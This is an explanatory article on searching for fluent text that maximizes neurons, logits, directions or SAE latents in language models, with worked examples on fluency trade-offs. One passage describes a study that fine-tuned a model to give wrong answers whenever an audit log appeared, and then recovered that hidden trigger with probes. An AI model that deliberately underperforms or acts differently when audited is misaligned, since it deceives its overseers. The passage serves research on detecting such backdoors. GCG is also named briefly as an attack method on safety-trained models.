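# Searching for fluent text that maximizes an internal activation of a language model

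## Searching for text that activates a chosen part of a language model

Activation maximization is a technique for studying neural networks. A researcher picks one number that the network computes internally and searches for the input that makes that number as large as possible. If the search finds only inputs about cooking, the number probably has something to do with cooking. The technique comes from work on image networks, where it is usually called feature visualization. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to apply it to language models, with difficulty. An unconstrained search over text tends to produce a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, so most methods now also reward fluency, even though this lowers the activation they reach.

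### From tokens to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) learned in training. Mathematically, each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else, and the lookup multiplies this vector by a matrix of all the embeddings. The methods that use gradients depend on treating the lookup as a multiplication.

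Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running total called the residual stream. Each token position has its own running total, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

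Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can hold information about a "river" mentioned earlier in the sentence. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which treat each position separately and consist of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation, one number for each token position. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. In the open model Pythia-12B, the residual stream has 5,120 entries, which makes roughly 20,000 neurons per layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the model's probabilities for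 the next token.

Neurons are awkward objects to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, and so stores them as overlapping directions that do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, expands it into a much longer vector $z$, and rebuilds $x$ from that:

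$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and training pushes most entries of $z$ to zero for any given input. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) give examples from Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one latent is active in passages about the Marvel films and another on words like "bit" and "little". In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) consider latents more precise targets than neurons because they are this specific, though they note that a latent corresponds to a single concept only in the ideal case.

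Call whichever number the researcher picks the target, and write $f(t)$ for its activation on a token sequence $t$. The problem is then to find

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t} f(t)$$

while the model's own weights stay fixed. Take neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which reacts strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". A search that starts from random tokens ought to end at text with phrases of that sort in it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, ran exactly this search, using prompts of 12 tokens.

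### The same search on images

On images the search is conceptually easy. An image is a grid of numbers, and the network's activations are differentiable with respect to those numbers. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

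where $\eta$ is a small step size. A researcher starts from random noise and repeats the step many times. Nothing guarantees the best image overall, since the procedure climbs to whatever peak is near its starting point, but it does climb.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that optimizing an image without a regularizer produces noise and fine, repetitive patterns that strongly activate the network but don't occur in real photographs. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks of a network. They attribute the problem partly to operations inside image networks that create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To address it, they add a regularizer, which is a penalty or constraint that favours natural-looking images.

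Some regularizers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also some legitimate edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest regularizers use a learned prior, which is a separate model of what real images look like, and keep the search close to images that are plausible under that model. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but they make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the prior. Text searches that reward fluency have the same problem, because a language model supplies the prior.

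Olah and colleagues argue that the dataset images that activate a neuron most show both the cause of the activation and whatever happens to accompany it, whereas optimization tends to separate the two. They used both methods. For one neuron, the optimized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

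### Why text is harder

A word cannot be changed gradually into another word, the way a pixel can be changed from green to red. A prompt of 12 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of $50{,}000^{12}$ possibilities, or about $2.4 \times 10^{56}$, which is too many for any computer to try. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but the smallest change that text allows is replacing one token with another, so the gradient does not determine which change to make next.

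One apparent way around this is to run gradient ascent on the embedding vectors, just as on pixels. This is possible because after the lookup step the model works on embeddings, which are continuous. Projection would then turn the result back into words by replacing each optimized vector with the nearest embedding that belongs to a real token.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried it on Imaginet, a small pre-transformer model. Imaginet consists of two recurrent networks that read image captions. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The optimized vectors activated the target neurons strongly but were far from any real word. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Projecting the vectors onto their nearest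 words produced text that activated the neurons less than phrases the researchers found by searching a corpus.

Their better idea was a relaxation, in which the search may use mixtures of tokens but must gradually give them up. At each position the one-hot vector becomes a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. By itself this was still not enough, since the best mixture can be an even blend of many words, which is unlike anything the model saw in training. The Gumbel-softmax trick therefore adds random noise $g$ and a temperature $\tau$:

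$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log p_{\text{smx}} + g}{\tau}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{smx}}$ stands for the ordinary softmax weights. At a high temperature the weights spread over many tokens. As $\tau$ falls they concentrate on a few, and at the end the researcher reads off the top word at each position.

Of the methods that Poerner and colleagues compared on 160 neurons, only this one beat corpus search. For one neuron in the visual network, the best five words from the corpus were "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimized input, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46 (the misspelling comes from the model's dictionary). It is not fluent, but it is informative because it omits "a" and "and". Optimized inputs for the visual network rarely contained function words, which suggests that this network ignores them. Corpus search could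 hardly have shown this, because real captions are full of function words. In the other network, which predicts words, the optimized input for a neuron tied to predicting "umbrella" kept the grammatical ending "under an", which suggests that this network had learned some syntax.

### Where the relaxation broke down

The method did not work reliably on a larger model. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) adapted feature visualization to BERT, a transformer that Google had published in 2018. They used the same Gumbel-softmax trick, but began each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Even so, the search often could not get back to the activation it had started with. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned to gibberish. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence,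 but not reliably.

To find the reasons, Bäuerle and Wexler compared the mixture's activation throughout each run with the activation they would get by replacing the mixture at every position with its top-ranked token. Early on, the mixture could reach a high activation by combining embeddings in a way that no single token could match, and the gap between the two values narrowed only as the temperature fell. A high score during the search therefore did not guarantee a high score for actual text.

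They also saw the cooling process discard the best token. At one position, "hands" would have activated the neuron more than any other token in the vocabulary, but the search gave it very little weight and then ruled it out. The only choices left were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. In another sentence, the token "for" produced a high activation, but its closest neighbours in embedding space did not. Gradient ascent relies on the activation rising as it approaches a peak, and the activation hardly rose near "for".

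The code probably didn't cause the failure, because the same procedure worked comparatively well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one. A whole layer supplies many numbers to match, so a half-right sentence scores better than a wrong one, which isn't the case for a single neuron that fires for one particular word.

Thompson and colleagues concluded from this history that the search should use only real tokens at every step, which avoids having to convert a mixture back into text. They built on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for attacking safety-trained models. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests those replacements in the model. Their extension, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds the reward for fluency.

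### Scanning a corpus instead

Most researchers who want to know what a neuron or latent responds to run the model over a large body of existing text, record the activations, and keep the passages with the highest ones, rather than searching for new text. These top dataset examples are as fluent as the corpus they come from. A scan can also return passages with moderate activations, which helps when a neuron or latent responds to different things at different strengths.

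Running the model over a passage computes every neuron's activation, so one scan of a dataset can cover thousands of targets in about the same time as one, whereas a search has to be run separately for each target. Thompson and colleagues put one EPO run at about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), and Cardoso and colleagues report around 80 seconds per run for the methods they tested on SAE latents. At 80 seconds each, the roughly 16,000 latents of one of the SAEs they used would take one GPU about fifteen days, and an SAE of that size for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take over a year. Search is therefore too slow for surveying a whole model. But for a single new direction, a few minutes of search takes much less compute than another pass over hundreds of millions of tokens.

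The compute needed for a scan does not depend on the number of targets, but it grows with the size of the corpus, and a scan can find only text that is in the corpus. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the corpora people scan are usually smaller than the model's training data, and that a scan cannot easily separate features that occur together, such as a topic and the language in which people tend to discuss it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) scanned up to 10 million tokens for text whose activations pointed in a given direction, and each doubling of the corpus raised the best cosine similarity by only about 0.025.

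In a third approach from the same work, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, to take any residual-stream direction as input and write text that activates it. The training takes a lot of compute but is done only once, and each new target then takes little. Their implementations of GCG and EPO used 82 and 280 times as much GPU time per target as the trained model needed to write 64 texts. They tested only this one model, so whether the approach works on other architectures is unknown. A researcher with a different model would have to train a new copy first, and with only a few directions to examine, the GPU time saved might not make up for the training.

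## What the search can maximize: neurons, output logits and directions

The target can be a neuron, a logit, a direction or an SAE latent. How a researcher defines $f(t)$ for each affects how hard the search is and what text it finds. Methods that use gradients also need $f(t)$ to change smoothly as the one-hot vectors change.

### Neurons and output logits

For a neuron, $f(t)$ is simply its activation at one token position:

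$$f(t) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input vector at that position, and $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's learned weights and bias. In Pythia-12B, $\sigma$ is the GELU function, a smooth curve that is near zero for very negative inputs and nearly equal to the input for large positive ones. It dips slightly below zero in between, so a few of the activations that Thompson and colleagues list are negative, such as −0.11 for a neuron in layer 27.

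A researcher can also look for text after which the model predicts a chosen token $g$. The obvious target would be that token's logit, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a high logit doesn't guarantee a likely token. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract the largest competing logit:

$$f(t) = m(t)_g - \max_{i \neq g} m(t)_i$$

where $m(t)_i$ is the logit of token $i$ after the prompt. (Their paper prints argmax instead of max, but argmax would return the competing token itself, not its logit.)

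This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and it is positive exactly when $g$ is the model's top prediction. One prompt for the target "dog" ended in "can quickly startle a" and scored −1.58, so the leading competitor was about five times as probable as "dog". Replacing "a" with "your" raised the score to 0.97, which made "dog" the top prediction and about 2.6 times as probable as the runner-up. (The search rejected any prompt that contained the word "dog" itself.)

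Graham and colleagues choose both tokens in advance. In one of their stories, a hiker checks the forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit, where the model predicts he is "triumphant". The search rewrites the sentence about his preparations to maximize the logit of "injured" minus the logit of "triumphant". A positive score means that "injured" has become more likely than "triumphant", though a third word may be more likely than either.

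### Directions in the residual stream

Any vector $v$ with as many entries as the residual stream can serve as a target. Thompson and colleagues score a prompt by

$$f(t) = \left(\frac{x_L(t) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^{T} v$$

where $x_L(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $L$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. The dot product is large when the normalized residual stream points the same way as $v$.

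The paper doesn't specify whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the entries of each vector or from many inputs. If they come from each vector, every normalized vector has the same length, so the search can raise the score only by turning the vector towards $v$. If they come from many inputs, the normalization keeps a few entries that are usually large from dominating the score.

Thompson and colleagues used random vectors, which are good for testing the search but have no meaning of their own. A more useful direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log in the prompt indicated an audit. When they used EPO to maximize the logits of wrong answers, it found no text resembling such a log. They then trained a probe to detect the audit logs and ran EPO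 on the probe's direction. The resulting text was much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, the probe needed labelled examples of the trigger, so this works only for a researcher who already knows roughly what to look for.

### SAE latents that are off

An SAE latent is harder to search for, because it is exactly zero most of the time. In the baseline design that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes, the activation of latent $i$ is

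$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(u_i), \qquad u_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_i$ are learned biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.

Suppose $u_i$ is −3 for the current prompt. A small change that raises it to −2.9 is progress, but $z_i$ stays at zero. The gradient of $z_i$ is therefore zero for every token at every position, so the search can't use it to choose between replacements. If the search also rewards fluency, only the fluency gradient remains, and following it leads towards ordinary text regardless of the latent.

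Newer SAEs have the same problem. The JumpReLU function outputs zero until $u_i$ passes a threshold learned for each latent, so a latent can be off even when $u_i$ is slightly positive. A TopK autoencoder sets all but the $k$ largest values at each position to zero, so whether a latent is on also depends on the values of the other latents. Graham and colleagues used SAEs of both kinds.

Most searches will start in this flat region. Graham and colleagues discarded any latent that was active on more than 2% of tokens, so the latents they kept have an activation of zero on at least 98% of tokens in ordinary text. A search without gradients does little better at this stage, because it cannot choose among candidates that all score zero.

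The simplest remedy is to leave out the threshold. In experiments on Google's Gemma 1 2B, researchers instead maximized $x \cdot d_i$, the dot product of the residual stream $x$ with the latent's column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix. This dot product has a useful gradient whether the latent is on or off. It also puts all latents on the same scale, so the same search settings can work for many of them.

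The disadvantage is that the results can't be compared with published SAE activations, such as those on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents along with their top dataset examples. The dot product leaves out the SAE's bias and scaling factor, so a prompt that scores 40 could activate the latent more than every published example or less than all of them. The encoder and decoder directions also differ somewhat, so a high dot product doesn't guarantee that the latent is active at all. Running the finished prompt through the SAE gives the latent's actual activation, which can be compared with the published values.

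The search can also maximize $u_i$ itself. It has a gradient everywhere, and with ReLU or JumpReLU it equals the published activation whenever the latent is on. Graham and colleagues may have done this, since some of their scores are negative and a thresholded latent cannot be negative.

### Which token counts

A neuron or latent has a separate activation $a_i$ at each of the prompt's $n$ tokens, and the search needs one number for the whole prompt. The usual choices are

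$$f_{\text{last}} = a_n, \qquad f_{\text{max}} = \max_i a_i, \qquad f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Cardoso and colleagues score the last token. Thompson and colleagues don't say which position they score for neurons, but nearly all of their prompts for the neuron that reacts to "for example" end with that phrase or a similar one, which is what we would expect if they scored only the last token.

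In these models, each position receives information only from earlier ones. Every token in the prompt can therefore affect the score when it is the activation at the last token. If the score is instead the maximum activation across positions, tokens after the peak affect only fluency.

Last-token scoring is a problem for a search that builds its prompt by appending tokens, because each new token becomes the one scored. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent that fires only on the token "foo". Once the prompt ends in "foo", appending any other token returns the score to zero, so the search keeps appending "foo", even if better context before a single "foo" would have raised the activation further. Their search can therefore also insert tokens in the middle of the prompt.

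Maximizing the mean activation across tokens favors text that keeps the target active throughout. That seems reasonable for a latent that responds to French, but not for one that responds to a semicolon. If a semicolon produces an activation of 10 and every other token produces zero, a ten-token prompt with one semicolon has a mean of 1, and the search can raise it most easily by adding more semicolons.

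Graham and colleagues tried both the maximum and the mean on 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B and found that the mean worked worse. When they optimized and scored the maximum, EPO's prompts beat the top dataset examples for about 95% of latents, counting only outputs within a set range of fluency. With the mean, they did so for 67%. Scores based on the mean were also erratic. After normalization, EPO's best results for each latent had a median of about 4 but ranged from −120 to 651.

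The way the results are normalized may be part of the problem. Top dataset examples are passages with one very high activation, and Graham and colleagues note that the mean activation over such a passage is often low. Dividing by a number close to zero can make a modest result look enormous. Graham and colleagues also chose their latents for variety, so many respond to single tokens, which puts the mean at a disadvantage. The maximum is the safer default, but their results don't rule out using the mean for a latent known to respond to whole passages.

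### Two latents at once

Sometimes a researcher wants text that activates two latents together, for instance to see whether two concepts can be present at the same position. Maximizing the sum of the two activations doesn't guarantee this, because a search can reach a high sum by raising only the latent that is easier to activate.

Cardoso and colleagues instead use an $L_{0.1}$ norm, which they took from earlier experiments with EPO. They don't write the formula out, but the standard definition for activations $a$ and $b$ is

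$$\|(a, b)\|_{0.1} = \left(|a|^{0.1} + |b|^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Raising a number to the power 0.1 compresses large values much more than small ones. For activations of 9 and 1, the terms are 1.246 and 1, and their sum raised to the tenth power is about 3,263. For 5 and 5, each term is 1.175, and the result is 5,120.

| Activations | Sum | $L_{0.1}$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 3,263 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5,120 |
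| 12 and 0 | 12 | 12 |

The sum is the same for the first two rows and higher for the third, even though one latent is off there. The norm is much higher for the balanced pair. Starting from 9 and 1, a small increase in the weaker activation raises the norm about seven times as much as the same increase in the stronger one.

The large numbers have no meaning in themselves. Dividing them by 1,024, which is $2^{10}$, gives 5 for the balanced pair and about 3.2 for the other, close to their geometric means of 5 and 3. Like a geometric mean, the norm is much less sensitive than a sum to differences in the latents' natural scales. Dot products can be negative, so a search that uses them must first add a constant and set any remaining negative values to zero.

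If two latents cannot be active at the same position, no formula for combining their activations will help. In GPT-2 Small, one latent responds to text about legalization and another to Wonder Woman. Researchers tried to write a sentence by hand that would activate both on one token. One readable attempt ended "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent was active on "Wonder-" and the legalization latent on "weed". If the search had taken each latent's maximum separately, this sentence would have counted as a success. EPO did find a prompt that activated both on the same token, but only when the researchers gave fluency very little weight, and neither latent reached the highest activation it could reach alone.

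Cardoso and colleagues had the same difficulty with pairs of latents that each respond to only a few tokens. Pairs worked better when at least one latent responded to a broad context. For the Marvel latent and the one for words like "bit", the search returned a prompt that ends "Avengers is bits", where the context suits the Marvel latent and the last token suits the "bit" latent.

The paper's most readable result combines the Marvel latent with one for text about magnets. It contains the words "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", which fit both topics because Tony Stark is a character in the Marvel films. Both latents respond to broad contexts, so both can still be active at the final "the". The paper gives the prompts but not the activations, so readers can't tell how evenly the norm balanced the two latents.

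### Putting activations on a common scale

Raw activations are hard to compare across targets. In one set of runs by Thompson and colleagues, the best reasonably fluent prompt reached an activation of 4.95 for a neuron in layer 12 and only 0.22 for one in layer 7. The layer 7 search may have failed, or that neuron may produce smaller activations in general. Cardoso and colleagues found that latents in later layers of Gemma 2 2B typically have much higher top activations than those in earlier layers, so an average of raw activations across layers would mostly reflect the later ones.

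For SAE latents, both Cardoso and colleagues and Graham and colleagues divide by the activation of the top dataset example:

$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{f(t^*)}{f(t_{\text{top}})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the search found text that produces a stronger activation than anything in the scanned text. The ratio depends on how much text was scanned, because adding text can raise the denominator but never lower it.

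It also requires the numerator and denominator to be measured in the same way, which can go wrong. In the results of Graham and colleagues, one dataset example has a normalized activation of 35.38, although by definition no dataset example should exceed 1. The recorded maximum for that latent therefore cannot match the activation measured in the experiment. An error of this size can distort an average over a hundred latents. Cardoso and colleagues add a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values, the rank that the optimized prompt would take among the top 15 dataset examples, from 1 (higher activation than all of them) to 16 (higher than none).

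A new direction has no top dataset example until someone scans a corpus for it. For their random directions, Thompson and colleagues instead ran 1,024 prompts of randomly chosen tokens and computed

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where $a$ is the optimized prompt's score and the other two numbers are the mean and standard deviation of the random prompts' scores. If random prompts average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a prompt that scores 5 has a $z$ of 6. This takes little compute, but it compares the result with random tokens, so a high $z$ doesn't show that the prompt beats ordinary text. It also suits directions better than thresholded latents. A rare latent might be zero on all 1,024 random prompts, which would make the standard deviation zero and $z$ undefined.

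The target's scale also matters during the search if the objective subtracts a penalty for unnatural text. The penalty can be negligible for a target with activations in the hundreds, but it can outweigh any gain in activation for a target that never exceeds 1. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for targets on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy, and they warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling.

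## Measuring fluency and trading it against activation

A researcher who wants to reward fluency needs to measure how natural a prompt is and decide how much activation to give up for that naturalness. EPO and the methods that build on it measure fluency using a language model's predictions.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A researcher can run a language model over a finished text and read off the probability $p$ that it gave to each token that actually came next. The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. It is zero for a token that the model was certain of, and it grows by about 0.69 each time the probability halves. The cross-entropy of a prompt with $n$ tokens is the average surprise:

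$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{H(t)}$. Take the text "The cat slept", with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| slept | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The surprises add up to 9.21, so the cross-entropy is 3.07 nats and the perplexity is $e^{3.07}$, or about 21.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 21.5 equally likely tokens.

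If "algebra" replaces "slept" and has a probability of 0.00001, its surprise is 11.5 nats. The cross-entropy rises to 5.91 and the perplexity to 368. The same replacement at the end of a 12-token prompt would add only 0.71 nats to the average. A replacement in the middle also changes the surprise of every later token, because the model now predicts those tokens from different text.

The first token is a special case because only a start-of-text marker precedes it. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 1 2B assigns high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" after this marker. The fluency reward favoured these fragments, so they dominated the start of the prompts. Putting the model's usual chat prefix before every prompt gave first tokens that at least made sense.

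### What counts as normal

Cross-entropy values are hard to interpret without a reference. Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus, and found a mean of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat prompts as within the normal range if they score below 6 nats, about two standard deviations above the mean. The mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and the 6-nat limit to about 400.

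These values are higher than developers usually report for language models, because 12 tokens give the model little context to predict from. A reference range therefore holds only for prompts of similar length. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of 10.8 nats on any text. One of the prompts Thompson and colleagues found for a neuron in layer 2 has a perplexity of 156,520, or 12.0 nats, so Pythia-12B predicted it worse than that uniform model would have.

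The reference range also depends on which model measures fluency. Thompson and colleagues used the model they were studying, Pythia-12B, but a different model would also work if it divides text into the same tokens. They report that measuring fluency with larger models produced prompts that people found easier to understand, but they give no figures.

### Checking the measure against human readers

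Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 texts from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The texts came in equal numbers from EPO, two extensions of EPO, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they asked to write suitable sentences. The raters agreed closely. Their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, where 1 would mean that both measures put the texts in the same order.

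That is a strong result, but all 80 texts came from the hiker story task. SAE latents often respond to program code, punctuation or foreign languages, and the study doesn't show whether cross-entropy matches human judgement for such text. The study also included no output from GCG, which produces the least natural text.

Pooling the four methods may also have raised the correlation. In the story task, GPT-4o's sentences had lower cross-entropy than EPO's. If readers also preferred GPT-4o's sentences, as seems likely, the difference between methods would by itself produce much of the correlation. Separate correlations for each method would show whether cross-entropy can also rank two EPO prompts for the same target, as a search requires. A smaller puzzle is why the human study includes 20 texts from one of the two EPO extensions. The paper's main story results leave that extension out because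 it needs an activation for each token, which the story task doesn't provide.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy is imperfect, because generic sentences and even plain repetition score well on it. The evidence supports using it as a rough measure to separate readable sentences from jumbled ones, but gives much weaker support for treating a half-nat difference as a real difference in readability.

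### One score from two numbers

Thompson and colleagues combine activation and fluency by subtraction:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

The fluency weight $\lambda$ is the most activation the search can lose in exchange for lowering the cross-entropy by one nat. At $\lambda = 0$, only activation counts. At $\lambda = 2$, a change that adds 1 to the activation and 0.4 nats to the cross-entropy improves the score by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the search would accept it, but it would reject the change if it added 0.6 nats.

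Cardoso and colleagues write the same thing as a loss to minimize, with both signs reversed. The version that Graham and colleagues print has inconsistent signs:

$$-f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Minimizing this expression would favour improbable text, and maximizing it would favour low activation. They describe a higher $\lambda$ as giving more fluent output, which fits the formula of Thompson and colleagues, so the expression is probably a misprint.

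A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show a prompt's activation and cross-entropy separately. The alternative is to compare prompts on both. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. A prompt with an activation of 3 at 5 nats dominates one with an activation of 2 at 6 nats, but not one with an activation of 4 at 6 nats, which activates the target more strongly. The Pareto frontier is the set of found prompts that no other found prompt dominates. If only activation and cross-entropy matter, there is no reason to choose a prompt outside the frontier.

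### Seven prompts for "dog"

Thompson and colleagues published a frontier of seven prompts from two EPO runs for the target "dog", where $f(t)$ is the logit of "dog" minus the largest competing logit. The last column below lists the natural logarithm of each prompt's perplexity, in nats.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | −1.58 | 72.05 | 4.28 |
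| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 91.08 | 4.51 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 1.13 | 93.97 | 4.54 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 207.67 | 5.34 |
| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 3.59 | 341.05 | 5.83 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,717.69 | 8.81 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 18,840.23 | 9.84 |

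None of the seven prompts dominates another, since each step down the table gains activation and loses fluency. The fluency lost per unit of activation gained also grows down the table. Going from the first prompt to the second adds 2.55 to the logit difference and loses only 0.23 nats of fluency, whereas the last step adds 0.05 and loses a whole nat.

The prompt with the best combined score depends on $\lambda$. The next table keeps the same row order and gives the scores at three values of $\lambda$, with the best in bold.

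| Logit difference | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | −2.01 | −5.86 | −44.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.15** |
| 1.13 | 0.68 | −3.41 | −44.30 |
| 3.24 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.12 |
| 3.59 | 3.01 | −2.24 | −54.73 |
| 4.57 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.56 |
| 4.62 | 3.64 | −5.22 | −93.82 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the winner is nearly the strongest prompt in the list, and it contains stray brackets and punctuation. At $\lambda = 10$ the winner is the nearly grammatical phrase that ends in "your". The scores can't be compared across columns, because each column subtracts a different multiple of the cross-entropy.

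The weight at which one winner gives way to the next follows from setting two scores equal. For two prompts with activations $f_1 < f_2$ and cross-entropies $H_1 < H_2$,

$$f_1 - \lambda H_1 = f_2 - \lambda H_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{H_2 - H_1}$$

This weight is the slope of the line between the two prompts on a graph of activation against cross-entropy. For the first pair it is $2.55 / 0.234$, or about 10.9. Above that weight the prompt ending in "a" scores highest, and just below it the prompt ending in "your" does. The remaining slopes, going down the table, are about 5.1, 2.7, 0.71, 0.33 and 0.05.

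Because these slopes fall steadily, each of the seven prompts is the best choice for some value of $\lambda$. The prompt with a logit difference of 3.24 is best for any $\lambda$ between 0.71 and 2.7, so moderate changes to the weight within that range don't affect the choice. Between 2.7 and 5.1, the best prompt has a logit difference of only 1.13.

Thompson and colleagues ran their search with eight weights from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. Of the seven prompts in the table, the first scores highest only at weights above 10.9, and the last only at weights below 0.05. Both are outside the search's range, so the published list probably comes from ranking the prompts again afterward with a wider range of weights.

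### Prompts that no weight selects

The "dog" list has no prompts with a cross-entropy between 5.83 and 8.81 nats. Suppose a search found one with a cross-entropy of 7.0 nats and a logit difference of 3.8. No prompt in the list would dominate it, because all those with lower cross-entropy also have lower logit differences. A researcher who wanted the strongest prompt below 7.5 nats would choose it.

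Yet it never wins on the combined score. To beat the prompt at 5.83 nats, it needs

$$\lambda < \frac{3.8 - 3.59}{7.0 - 5.83} \approx 0.18$$

and to beat the one at 8.81 nats, it needs

$$\lambda > \frac{4.57 - 3.8}{8.81 - 7.0} \approx 0.42$$

No number satisfies both conditions.

The graph shows why. All points with the same combined score lie on a straight line with slope $\lambda$. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes the method as pushing such a line across the graph as far as it will go. Here the line moves up, towards higher activation, and the method selects the last prompt it touches. The straight line between the two neighbouring prompts is at an activation of 3.97 at 7.0 nats. The invented prompt lies below that line, in a dent in the frontier, so the moving line touches one of the neighbours last, whatever its slope.

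This is a general limit of scores that add up several goals with fixed weights. With positive weights, the winner is always on the frontier, since any prompt that dominated it would have a better score. For the reverse, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states a theorem that every point on the frontier wins for some choice of weights if the frontier has no dents, meaning that the set of achievable values is convex once everything worse is added to it. A finite set of prompts may not meet this condition. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for points like the invented prompt, and notes that weighted sums can miss them whenever the options are discrete. If the whole frontier bends inwards, weighted sums find only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows.

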